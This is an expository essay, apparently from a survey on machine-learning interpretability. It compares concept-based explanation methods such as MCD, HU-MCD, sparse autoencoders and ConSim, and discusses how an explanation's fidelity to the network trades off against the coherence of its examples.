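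The faithfulness measures had correlations of about 0.5 with each other, but only 0.0 to 0.3 with the readability measures. The results were similar in other layers of Pythia and in GPT-2, another small language model. So we can't infer much about how much a concept matters to the model from whether its words belong together. The results don't show that readable concepts matter less, since a trade-off would produce negative correlations.

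The result is only indirect evidence about fidelity. Li and colleagues changed one concept at a time, so they measured something closer to each concept's importance than to the fidelity of a whole explanation.

A concept's readability can also differ between its inputs and its outputs. The input and output measures had a correlation below 0.15, so a concept that responds to a clear set of words may promote words that have little in common. Most explanations show only the inputs that activate a concept, so their readers would miss this.

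### Comparing the regions behind a concept

For images, Li and colleagues suggested cutting each picture into segments and comparing the segments' embeddings, but they didn't test this. *FaCT* compares images pixel by pixel. It builds its concepts into the network, but its C²-score can also assess concepts from post-hoc methods such as CRAFT.

The score uses DINOv2, an image network that learned from photographs without labels, to supply a list of features for every part of an image. A second program enlarges these to one list per pixel. The calculation then has three steps:

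embedding of image I = sum over pixels of (pixel's features × pixel's share of the concept's activation)
consistency = sum over pairs of different images I and J of S(I) × S(J) × cosine(embedding of I, embedding of J)
C²-score = average consistency of the concepts − consistency of a random concept

S(I) is image I's share of the concept's total activation across the images being compared. For a "helmet" concept, the embedding should mostly represent the helmets, even if one cyclist is on a beach and another is in a city.

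The random concept highlights arbitrary regions of the same images. Its consistency was 0.0005 over all of ImageNet but averaged 0.4008 within single classes, because pictures of one class already resemble each other. Without the subtraction, methods that find concepts one class at a time would score higher just because of this resemblance. But the subtraction may overcorrect. A concept found only in zebra photographs would lose about 0.4, so even with perfect consistency it would score about 0.6, while a concept shared between classes could score close to 1.

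The printed formula also depends slightly on how many images activate a concept, because it leaves out each image's comparison with itself. Ten identical and equally active images would have a consistency of 0.9, and five would have 0.8.

On the last block of a ResNet-50, the average score was 0.37 for FaCT's concepts and 0.09 for the network's original channels (its individual activation numbers). FaCT's concepts also scored higher than CRAFT's. On bird photographs, the score for the last block of a smaller network rose from 0.32 to 0.58, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

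The researchers compared the score with ratings from the study with 38 volunteers. Every volunteer tended to rate concepts with higher scores more highly. The rank correlation was above 0.4 for 33 people and above 0.7 for 20. This is encouraging, but the volunteers rated how interpretable each concept was, not how alike its examples were, and the researchers acknowledge that a study designed for the score could show more. The volunteers also rated both FaCT's concepts and the original channels. If the comparison includes both, some of the correlation may come from the large difference between the two groups.

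### Comparing whole images

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach and colleagues propose a simpler measure. They studied CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, and called a neuron monosemantic if the images that activate it are alike. For each neuron or concept, they rescale the activations to run from 0 to 1 and compute

monosemanticity = sum of a(n) × a(m) × cosine(n, m) ÷ sum of a(n) × a(m)

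over all pairs of different images n and m. Here a(n) is the rescaled activation for image n, and the cosine compares the embeddings of the two images in a separate network.

Suppose three images have activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The cosine is 0.9 for the first two images, 0.2 for the first and third, and 0.1 for the second and third. Multiplying the activations in each pair gives weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is 0.748 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.76. A plain average of the cosines would be 0.4. The score is higher because the third image, which is unlike the other two, barely activates the concept, so its pairs get little weight.

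(The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs, but the text describes a weighted average, and only that fits the results. With 50,000 images, a concept active on just ten of them could otherwise score no more than 0.00000004, whereas the best concepts reach 1.)

CLIP's original neurons in the last layer scored about 0.01 on average when DINOv2 supplied the embeddings. A sparse autoencoder with four times as many concepts averaged 0.23. Pach and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders separate concepts much better than neurons do.

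That may well be true, but the measure probably exaggerates the difference. It hardly distinguished between the best and worst of the original neurons, which both scored 0.01, probably because an ordinary neuron has some intermediate value for almost every image. After rescaling, thousands of images with moderate activations outweigh the few at the top, and the score comes close to the average similarity between photographs in the collection. A neuron whose 16 strongest images all showed koalas could still score about 0.01. A sparse autoencoder sets most activations to exactly zero, so unrelated images drop out of the score. Readers normally see only the strongest examples, so the score doesn't quite describe what they see.

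Sparser autoencoders scored higher but reconstructed the activations less accurately. With one concept active at a time, the average score was 0.37, and the autoencoder accounted for 31% of the variation in the activations. With 50 active, the average score fell to 0.07, and the autoencoder accounted for 75% of the variation. This is another trade-off between example coherence and reconstruction, although some of it may come from how the score treats weak activations.

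The score also favours narrow concepts. Pach and colleagues trained an autoencoder on photographs of living species, using a design that puts broad concepts first and specialised ones later. The average score was 0.06 for the broadest group and 0.24 for the most specialised. A concept active on every plant and nothing else would be easy to name, but it would score badly because plants such as cacti and water lilies don't look much alike.

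### Whose idea of likeness?

All these measures take their similarities from a neural network, and the choice of network can change the result a great deal. Pach and colleagues computed their score with DINOv2 and again with a smaller version of CLIP. These are the averages for the last layer:

| What they scored | Similarities from DINOv2 | Similarities from the smaller CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's original neurons | 0.01 | 0.48 |
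| Sparse autoencoder, four times as many concepts | 0.23 | 0.62 |

Both columns use the same neurons and photographs, yet a score of 0.48 would be excellent in one and ordinary in the other. A score therefore can't be interpreted without a baseline and the name of the network used to compute it.

The two networks' scores agree much more closely on which concepts are more coherent. Pach and colleagues showed people 1,000 pairs of image grids, each grid holding the 16 images that most activated a neuron or concept, and asked which grid's images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Three people judged each pair, and both versions of the score matched the majority choice about four times in five. These measures are therefore safer for ranking concepts than for deciding whether a single concept is coherent.

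A similarity score that agrees with people on most pairs of images can still be wrong about particular kinds. Suppose a concept responds to fine parallel lines and its examples are a zebra, a radiator and a barcode. A person might notice the lines, but a network that mainly encodes kinds of object would give the images a low similarity score. Now suppose a concept responds to a photographer's watermark that happens to appear on pictures of terriers. The images would get a high similarity score, and readers would wrongly name the concept "terrier". The C²-score is less prone to this mistake because it weights the pixels that activate the concept, as long as the method has located them correctly.

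The upsampler used for the C²-score introduced one such quirk. It gave all pixels some baseline similarity, so a point on a broom resembled points in unrelated pictures. *FaCT* largely removed this similarity by subtracting the average features of the whole dataset.

Using the explained network's own embeddings wouldn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues took theirs from the language model they were explaining, but from its input layer, where each token has the same embedding in every context. They point out that "north", "South" and "northern" seem nearly the same to a person, but that nobody knows whether the model treats them as the same. ACE has the same problem when it clusters image segments by their activations.

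Tests in which people pick the odd image out or match a region to a concept don't rely on a network's measure of similarity, but they are too expensive for thousands of concepts. Li and colleagues recommend their measure for large-scale screening and human judgment for more rigorous work. Results from Pach and colleagues suggest that people are most needed when two concepts have similar scores. The DINOv2 scores always agreed with the majority of people when they differed by more than 0.8, but only 56% of the time, little better than chance, when they differed by less than 0.1.

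## When the two criteria disagree, and why

Suppose one concept vector responds equally strongly to cat faces and car fronts, and a class score depends on it. The concept's prototypes are three cat faces and three car fronts, and the network gives each photograph a class score of 10. A surrogate that uses the vector reproduces all six scores, so its fidelity is 100%. But only six of the 15 possible pairs of photographs match (three pairs of cats and three of cars), so the concept's coherence, measured as the share of matching pairs, is 40%.

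A researcher who wanted tidier examples could keep only "cat face". Every pair of examples would then match, but the surrogate would score each car 0 instead of 10. Its errors would add up to 30 and the network's scores to 60, so fidelity would fall to 50%. The researcher could instead split the vector into two concepts, each with three matching examples.

| Explanation | Number of concepts | Matching pairs within a concept | Fidelity |
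|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vector whole | 1 | 40% | 100% |
| Keep only "cat face" | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Split it into "cat face" and "car front" | 2 | 100% | 100% |

Splitting works only if the activations differ in some other way. Say each activation is two numbers and the class score equals the first. If cats produce (10, 4) and cars produce (10, 0), these can serve as two concept vectors. If both produce (10, 0), later layers can't distinguish them, and neither can any reducer working on this layer. Splitting also gives the reader one more concept to remember, which matters little here but a lot if hundreds of vectors need splitting.

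*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) reports a real split of this kind in a network trained on ImageNet. Neuron 35 in one layer responded strongly to apples and to sports, and also to a few images dominated by a net-like pattern. The researchers used the whole layer's activations to cluster the images that activated the neuron most, and discarded outliers. This gave two concept vectors, each with a much clearer theme than the neuron.

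### Units with several meanings

Using single neurons as concept vectors makes high fidelity easy to get. If we treat the 2,048 numbers in ResNet50's last layer as 2,048 concepts, with the network's own weights as their importances, the weighted sum equals the class score apart from a constant, because the explanation just restates the last layer. But this doesn't guarantee that the examples for each concept will be coherent.

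Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described each neuron of an image classifier with a logical formula of up to ten labelled concepts, such as "towers or bathrooms". They inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found that the concepts formed a meaningful combination in 69% of them. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

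The 31% depends on which concepts count as unrelated. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons, which share the meaning "cutlery", from one that responds to dice and poetry, but acknowledges that the distinction is subjective. Automatic measures don't resolve this, because they can disagree. *CBM-Bench* (2026) applied two of them to concept bottleneck models, which are networks built to make predictions through concepts. All the models were polysemantic according to the measure based on entropy, but models that used sparse autoencoders scored much better on the measure based on how varied the images for a concept look.

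The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also gives as a cause. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves many neurons. Cat faces and car fronts can share a neuron with little interference if they rarely appear together and other neurons show which of them is present. If this hypothesis is right, the meanings of many mixed neurons can be separated using information from other neurons in the layer.

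Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do this for a whole layer at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained one with about a million concepts on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. They inspected 50 neurons and 50 of the autoencoder's concepts by hand and found that the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret. The concepts also did better than the neurons when 100 of each were scored automatically. In terms of the cat-and-car example, they chose to split, which gave them a very long list of concepts.

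### What MCD leaves over

An explanation's fidelity can also come from a component that means nothing to the reader. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff let each concept span several directions, so that a few concepts can cover more of what the network uses. They cluster the activations so that each cluster lies close to a flat subspace, then apply PCA to each cluster to find the directions that span its subspace. The directions that no concept covers form one extra component, the orthogonal complement.

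At the last layer, the class score then splits into contributions:

φ · w = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n + r_⊥

Here φ holds the image's activations averaged over the grid, w holds the weights for the class, r₁ to r_n are the contributions of the n concepts, and r_⊥ is the contribution of the complement. The sum is exact, apart from the constant that the last layer adds. Exactness alone is not evidence that the concepts are good ones, because the complement would make up the difference even if the concepts were chosen at random.

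Vielhaben and colleagues also measure how much of the weight vector the concepts cover:

η = 1 − |w_⊥|² ÷ |w|²

where w_⊥ is the part of w that lies in the complement. In their experiments they chose the number of concepts for each class so that η reached 0.5, which leaves half of the squared length of w uncovered. The effect of this on the class score varies from image to image. Suppose the weights are (1, 1) and the concepts cover only the first number, so that η is 0.5. An image with activations (9, 1) scores 10, and the concepts account for 9 of that. An image with activations (1, 9) also scores 10, but the concepts account for only 1.

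The main example is a photograph of a police van. The prototypes suggested five concepts: windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, a building and tyres. The complement covered mostly background and was the only component that lowered the class score, so the five concepts alone overstated that score.

Vielhaben and colleagues drew heat maps for MCD's complement, so Kumar and Ahuja's objection that users can't see such leftovers is slightly too strong for MCD. However, a heat map shows where the complement is active, not what it stands for. By construction, the complement collects whatever the concepts missed, so there is no reason to expect its examples to share a theme.

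### Making MCD's concepts easier to understand

Vielhaben and colleagues avoided pushing their concepts towards what people find interpretable because they worried that doing this after training could make a network look more interpretable than it is. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. Its method, HU-MCD, keeps MCD's arithmetic but changes where the concepts come from.

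MCD treats each position on the activation grid as a separate item, which produces blocky heat maps that don't follow the outlines of objects. HU-MCD first cuts 400 photographs per class into segments with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose program that finds objects and their parts. It then runs each segment through the classifier, using a masking technique that removes most of the influence of the surroundings, and clusters the resulting activations as MCD does.

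Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with MCD and ACE by repeating the matching task from ICE with 41 people, who each answered 15 questions, five per method. They also asked participants which concepts they recognised and what they would call them.

| Result | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts that people recognised | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
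| Concepts that people recognised and described differently from the others | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts in a class | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD's lead in correct matches is large and statistically significant (p < 0.001 against each of the other methods). MCD's low score agrees with the result of the ConEx study.

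People said they recognised half of MCD's concepts but matched fewer than a third. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute this gap to concepts that resembled each other too closely. A reader who sees zebra stripes under three headings can recognise each one and still not know which is which. The descriptions support this explanation, since people used more similar words for MCD's different concepts than for those of the other methods. MCD's problem was therefore at least partly repetition, and not only mixtures like the cats and cars.

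Some of HU-MCD's advantage may come from its pictures. A segment cut along the outline of a tyre is easier to recognize than a blurred patch over the same tyre, even if the concept vectors behind them are equally good. The study covered only ten classes, and participants could choose up to three answers or none, so the exact score expected from guessing is hard to determine.

Grobrügge and colleagues tested fidelity on 500 photographs with deletion and insertion tests, hiding or revealing the segments in order of importance. Accuracy fell fastest with HU-MCD when they hid segments. When they revealed segments, HU-MCD did as well as MCD or better, while ACE was close to random. The usual objections to deletion tests apply, and Vielhaben and colleagues add that a single concept covering the whole object would produce the steepest possible fall but tell the reader nothing new. HU-MCD also scored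 higher than MCD on SURF, which avoids deletion, when there were few concepts.

With few concepts, HU-MCD improved readability without an apparent loss of fidelity, so MCD's poor readability can't simply have been a consequence of its fidelity. But HU-MCD's concepts are still incomplete. In the example that Grobrügge and colleagues use to introduce the method, the completeness score is 0.66, so about a third of the weight vector's squared length lies outside the concepts. They also excluded segments that mainly matched the complement from their tests, assuming that these carried little meaning.

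Using SAM's segments may still make the network look more interpretable than it is. SAM was trained on outlines that people had checked or drawn, so its segments tend to match things that people see as units. If a classifier relied on haze or on the overall colour of a scene, no segment would isolate that feature. HU-MCD did find that human hands were a concept for "tailed frog", so it can reveal an unwanted association, at least when the object involved has an outline.

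### Examples from one dataset

Examples can also belong together and still give the wrong idea of a concept. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers. They picked neurons from its final layer and read the ten sentences that activated each one most.

The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly had a clear theme in each of three datasets, but the theme was different each time. Among questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had seen only one of these sets would have given the neuron a name that didn't fit the other two.

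Bolukbasi and colleagues used about 625,000 sentences from four datasets to find out how common this was. Two people read each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Some of the top examples came from neurons and some from random directions in activation space.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets read | Both readers found a pattern |
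|---|---|---|
| Most active for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Most active for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. It is more troubling that the top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons, since nobody would expect a random direction to be a unit that BERT uses.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. One is that the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentence furthest along a given direction is of a different kind in each dataset. A linear classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. Another cause is that BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. They checked this by comparing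 the distances among the top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more when readers had found a pattern in the sentences than when they had not (0.026 against 0.010, p = 0.0004).

The remaining cause was that readers differed in how many patterns they found. One found patterns in 56% of the sets, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per set.

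Unusual sentences explain only part of the effect. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest supplied 48% of all top examples, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top examples for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences.

BERT may still have meaningful directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into fifths by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. About 1.6% of the pairs of neurons and words showed the same steady trend in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. Steady trends within a single dataset were much more common, appearing in 23% to 30% of pairs.

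The experiment didn't measure fidelity, but a fidelity score wouldn't have exposed the problem. A surrogate uses the value of neuron 221, not its name, so it would work equally well whether the reader calls the neuron "songs" or "dates". In the cat-and-car example, a researcher who had only pet photographs would see six cats and get 100% matching pairs and 100% fidelity, but the name "cat face" would fail on a photograph of a street.

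A similar problem can occur within one dataset, because the top examples come from one end of the concept's range. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divided each neuron's activations into ranges, from weak to strong, and described each range separately. Of 128 randomly chosen neurons in image networks, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found at the top. Weaker activations often came from the surroundings of whatever produced the strong ones. Some of the weaker activations had labels such as "black or blue or grey", which suggest no particular subject.

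The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since examining more ranges gives more chances of finding something unrelated. Weak activations may also matter less to the class score. But a surrogate uses activations of every strength, while the reader sees only prototypes with the strongest ones, and so may learn little about how the concept affects an ordinary photograph.

### Concepts from networks that have learned nothing

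If the examples resemble each other because of the data, they should still do so in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each. In some they replaced every weight with random numbers of a similar size, and in others they kept the trained token embeddings and randomized the rest. They also used the networks as they were before training.

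As a control, the researchers fed the trained network fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so the same word was represented by different numbers each time it appeared. They trained sparse autoencoders on all the versions of the network and scored the interpretability of 100 concepts from each autoencoder.

For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The control's low score rules out the possibility that any autoencoder would score well on any data. Unlike the control, the random networks had consistent inputs. The word "papers" always started from the same numbers, so the activations still carried information about which word was present.

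Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each concept's activation spread across tokens. A concept that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones, where a typical concept responded to a single word, such as "trainers", "small" or "tasks". Such concepts are easy to describe and have perfectly coherent examples. Only the trained networks had many concepts that covered a variety of words and still matched their descriptions.

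These results don't show that autoencoders find nothing real in trained networks, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim this. The gap between trained and random networks was also wider for the smallest models. Heap and colleagues even suggest that an autoencoder might describe a random network faithfully, since passing on a word's identity is a simple computation.

Later experiments have partly supported this result and partly qualified it. Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network but restricted the autoencoder. They reported high interpretability under a fairly mild restriction, which required each concept vector to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That allows an angle of up to about 37 degrees, which leaves some room for learning. When they instead fixed at random what each concept responded to, only about 30% of the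 concepts scored above 0.7. Reconstruction was also worse, with 60% of the variation in the activations accounted for, compared with 79% under the milder restriction and 85% for a fully trained autoencoder. They present their work as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a contrary result from a method that looks for readable features in a network's own dimensions, without an autoencoder. On three language models, detection scores averaged 0.76 to 0.84 for trained networks and 0.60 to 0.68 for random ones, where 0.5 is chance. An open-ended search of the random networks, with 200 attempts on each, produced a single candidate, which grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". The paper attributes the scores above chance to similarities between input embeddings that survive random weights, an explanation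 close to one that Heap and colleagues propose.

The two findings may be compatible. The autoencoders for the largest Pythia model had more than 180,000 concepts, enough to give every common word its own. A few thousand raw dimensions are too few for that. If this explains the difference, the high scores on random networks come partly from the size of the autoencoder, and a researcher using ICE with ten concepts has less reason to worry about this problem.

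This also happens with image networks. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders on CLIP with an untrained one. The untrained autoencoder scored higher on one of the measures tested, which checks whether two sets of features agree about which images are neighbours.

More demanding tests can separate learned concepts from random ones. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compared an autoencoder's concepts with the same number of random directions and with single neurons, using a language model's activations on descriptions of clinical trials. The autoencoder's concepts detected 58 of the attributes that experts had marked in the texts, compared with 19 for the random directions and 5 for the neurons. *SAE-Audit* also tested whether each concept's name was accurate. On a standard version of the test, 46% of the autoencoder's concepts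 passed, about twice the 20% for random directions. On a harder version, 25% passed, about six times the 4% for random directions.

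## Which criterion should decide when they disagree?

Akpudo and colleagues propose accepting a coherent explanation even if its fidelity is low, and rejecting an incoherent one however high its fidelity. Their rule concerns spectral coherence, but it is more interesting when applied to example coherence, because it then concerns what a reader can learn from the pictures.

In the cat-and-car example, we would then reject the mixed vector (100% fidelity, 40% coherence) and could accept "cat face" alone (50% fidelity, 100% coherence), although it leaves out half of the high-scoring photographs.

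### What the reader receives

The surrogate's perfect fidelity doesn't show how well a reader's version of the explanation predicts the network's scores, because the surrogate uses concept vectors, while the reader gets pictures and has to work out what they have in common. A reader who sees three cat faces and three car fronts might decide that the concept is "cat face", dismiss the cars as mistakes, and expect a car front to score 0, when the network gives it 10. On the six photographs, this reader's version has a fidelity of 50%, the same as the version that left out the cars. Another reader might notice that eyes and headlights are both pairs of shiny circles, and expect a high score for an owl.

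*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that explanations lose accuracy in this way. The researchers recruited 125 people online and gave most of them explanations that were weighted sums of named concepts, such as "bed" and "lamp" for the class "bedroom". Participants marked which concepts they could see in a photograph, and a program used their answers to calculate scores for four classes. The researchers chose only photographs for which the correct concept labels led to the network's prediction, so label agreement was 100% by design. Label agreement fell to between 63% and 65% when the participants' answers replaced the correct labels.

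These concepts had names, so mixed prototypes can't have caused the errors. People misjudged which concepts were in the pictures. They would presumably have made more errors if they had also had to guess what each concept meant.

This supports the half of the rule that rejects incoherent explanations, but not accepting unfaithful ones. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which concerns software that identifies fake reviews, warns that users can find a faithful explanation opaque or arbitrary, and that an explanation that suits them may have little to do with what the model did.

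### What a rejection throws away

The main objection to the rule is that an incoherent explanation may describe the network accurately. When no reducer can separate the cats from the cars, any explanation with coherent examples will omit something that affects the score. If the class is "cat", a developer would want to know that cars score 10. Under the rule, the developer would discard the explanation that shows this fault and could keep one that omits it.

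A reader who sees the mixed prototypes can also name the concept "cat face or car front", which predicts all six scores correctly. Seeing only cats would give them no reason to think about cars. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that people tend to defer to automated systems, and that a convincing but badly chosen explanation can lead them to follow a wrong output. It also warns that overly complex explanations can make people distrust good outputs, so showing everything carries a risk too.

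Readers may not notice when prototypes are mixed, since people in the ICE study couldn't tell they were misreading PCA's concepts. A name with "or" also stops being useful if a concept has eight unrelated themes instead of two. But these are problems with how the researcher presents the concept. The researcher could group the prototypes by theme and label the concept as a mixture, which would help the reader without hiding what the network does.

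### Averages, minimum standards and separate scores

Here is how several ways of deciding apply to the three explanations in the example.

| Way of deciding | Keep the vector whole | Keep only "cat face" | Split into two concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity and coherence, separately | 100% and 40% | 50% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Accept-or-reject rule | Reject | Can accept | Accept |
| Simple average | 70% | 75% | 100% |
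| At least 80% on each | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| At least 95% fidelity, then the most coherent | Second choice | Fail | First choice |

Splitting is the best option under every method in the table whenever the activations allow it. When splitting is impossible, the methods differ, and the simple average is higher for the explanation that omits the cars than for the one that keeps everything.

Akpudo and colleagues chose an average because it avoids overemphasising one measure and is less sensitive to fluctuations in either. This makes sense for two noisy measurements of the same thing. When fidelity and coherence measure different things, however, an average lets ten points of coherence make up for ten points of lost fidelity, and nobody has shown that this is a fair exchange. The result also depends on the weighting and on how coherence is measured. If fidelity counted for 55% of the total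 instead of 50%, the mixed vector would win by 73% to 72.5%. If we measured coherence as the share of prototypes in the largest theme, the mixed vector's coherence would be 50% and the equally weighted averages would be the same.

A minimum on each criterion prevents this kind of compensation. If no explanation passes, the researcher has to try another layer or admit that this one has no explanation that is both faithful and easy to read, which is itself a useful finding. The minimum is hard to set, however. An explanation with 79% fidelity isn't much worse than one with 81%, and a threshold of 95% means little unless the researcher also specifies the surrogate, since ICE and CRAFT can pass one test of fidelity and fail another badly.

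For ConceptSHAP, Yeh and colleagues advise keeping completeness high and then making the concepts as coherent as possible. This suggests the method in the table's last row, which first rejects explanations with low fidelity and then chooses the most coherent of the rest. Akpudo and colleagues give the two criteria the opposite priority.

Researchers can also report both scores and leave the choice to the user. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (2024) does this for networks with built-in concepts. It measures faithfulness by how much the predicted class's probability falls when the relevant concepts are removed, compared with removing randomly chosen ones. It measures consistency by how accurately a classifier can tell images in which a concept is strong from images in which it is weak. Separate scores are enough to show that splitting the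 cat-and-car vector beats both alternatives, because it is at least as good on each criterion. They don't settle the choice between the other two, but they show what the user would give up with each.

### When an approximation is good enough

Every concept explanation leaves something out, so demanding perfect fidelity would rule out nearly all of them. Philosophers of science have long dealt with a similar problem, because many successful scientific models are strictly false. One of the two that *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) compares is the ideal gas law, which treats gas particles as if they never interact. Real particles do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the result. Physicists can check this by adding interaction terms to the equation and seeing that they contribute almost nothing.

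The other model comes from the Dutch health institute, which used it in 2021 to estimate how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption was later dropped. Sullivan adopts, as a working hypothesis, an influential view that a simplification is legitimate if it distorts only things that don't affect the outcome.

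She turns this idea into three possible tests. If b is the network and e is the explanation, they are:

- **Map:** e(x) = b(x) for every input x.
- **Elimination:** b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of input features and Y is any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- **Probability:** one of the other tests holds with a probability above some threshold t.

Label agreement combines the first and third tests. Sullivan suggests that even 80% may be too low for a causal explanation. She also thinks an explanation may need to pass both the map and elimination tests, because the map test doesn't check which features the explanation picked out.

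Sullivan applied these tests to methods that score individual input features, but they also apply to the cat-and-car example. The explanation that keeps only "cat face" treats car fronts as irrelevant. Removing the car front from a photograph would change the score from 10 to 0, so the explanation fails the elimination test and is more like the nitrogen model than the gas law.

The explanation could still be useful with a label such as "explains the scores of cats only". Within that limit, its fidelity is 100%. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, calls truth within stated limits "bounded factivity" and argues that approximate explanations can give real understanding if people know where the explanations depart from the model. Oh concedes that the idea still lacks measurable criteria.

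A fidelity report would have to contain more than a percentage to meet this condition. An explanation that halves every score and one that gives cars a score of 0 both have a fidelity of 50% on the six photographs. A reader who knows about the halving can double the scores, and a reader who knows about the cars can avoid using the explanation on them, but the percentage alone doesn't reveal either error. The report should therefore identify the surrogate and the images tested, and break down the errors by kind of image. It should also include how much the scores change when the remainder is put back, which is like adding the missing terms to the gas equation.

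This information also has to reach the reader. Sullivan notes that the gas law works partly because its users know enough physics to see where it is inaccurate, whereas many people who receive explanations of AI systems know little about how those systems work. A warning in a technical appendix wouldn't help them.

So the rule is right that an explanation with low fidelity can be acceptable, but only if someone has found out where it fails and told the reader. Its coherence doesn't make it acceptable. For example, someone would have to test the explanation on cars before labeling it "cats only".

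### Judging explanations by use

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) describes the idea of an explanation without a purpose as the most important misconception in the field. If the purpose is to help someone predict what a network will do, we can test that directly. The difficulty is that comparing many methods takes a large number of people. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models as stand-ins for them. Their test works as follows:

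1. Extract concepts from a late layer of a text classifier, for example one that sorts short biographies by profession.
2. Describe each concept, either by the five words that activate it most or by a label that another language model has proposed.
3. Tell the stand-in what the task is and which concepts matter for each class, using plus and minus signs for their importance.
4. Show it 20 texts with the classifier's predictions. Some versions of the test skip this step, and others add the important concepts for each text.
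5. Give it 20 new texts without any explanation and ask what the classifier predicted.
6. Calculate the share of predictions that it guessed correctly.

The classifier got half of the 40 texts wrong, so a stand-in that ignored the explanation and gave the correct answers would score only about 50%.

Poché and colleagues ran more than 23,000 of these tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, on four collections of texts. Because scores from different collections and classifiers aren't comparable, they treated each set-up as a vote and ranked the methods by how many others they beat. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions that vary independently of each other, and SVD, which CDISCO uses, is closely related to PCA.

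| Source of the concepts | Rank | Comparisons won against no explanation (ties count half) | Average difference in accuracy from no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 65% | +7.6 points |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 (tied) | 57% | +3.9 points |
| ICA | 2 (tied) | 57% | +3.5 points |
| Single neurons | 4 | 53% | +2.1 points |
| No explanation | 5 | – | – |
| PCA | 6 | 47% | −1.8 points |
| SVD | 7 | 44% | −2.8 points |

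NMF also outperformed PCA in the ICE study, which used people and photographs. PCA and SVD reconstruct activations well, but on average the stand-in did slightly worse with their concepts than with no explanation.

NMF came first, but it requires non-negative activations, so Poché and colleagues modified and retrained two of the classifiers to use it. Its average lead over single neurons was also only one point in the set-ups where they could compare the two.

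The test evidently measures something that fidelity doesn't, because changing only the concepts' descriptions changed the results. Lists of words generally worked better than the proposed labels. Across methods, success in the test had rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.46 with four measures of faithfulness. Its strongest correlation was with the share of concepts active at once (−0.62), so methods that used fewer of their concepts for each text tended to do better. Poché and colleagues conclude that the test captures a trade-off between faithfulness and complexity. However, four of their seven complexity measures had weak positive correlations with success, and they did not measure example coherence.

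### Is the stand-in good enough?

A language model can often classify a text without an explanation, so it may not use the one it is given. Poché and colleagues checked for this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Explanations made no clear difference with the real names, but with the anonymous labels, explanations from the three best methods raised accuracy by 15 points when the language model was given no example predictions and by about 6 points when it was given some.

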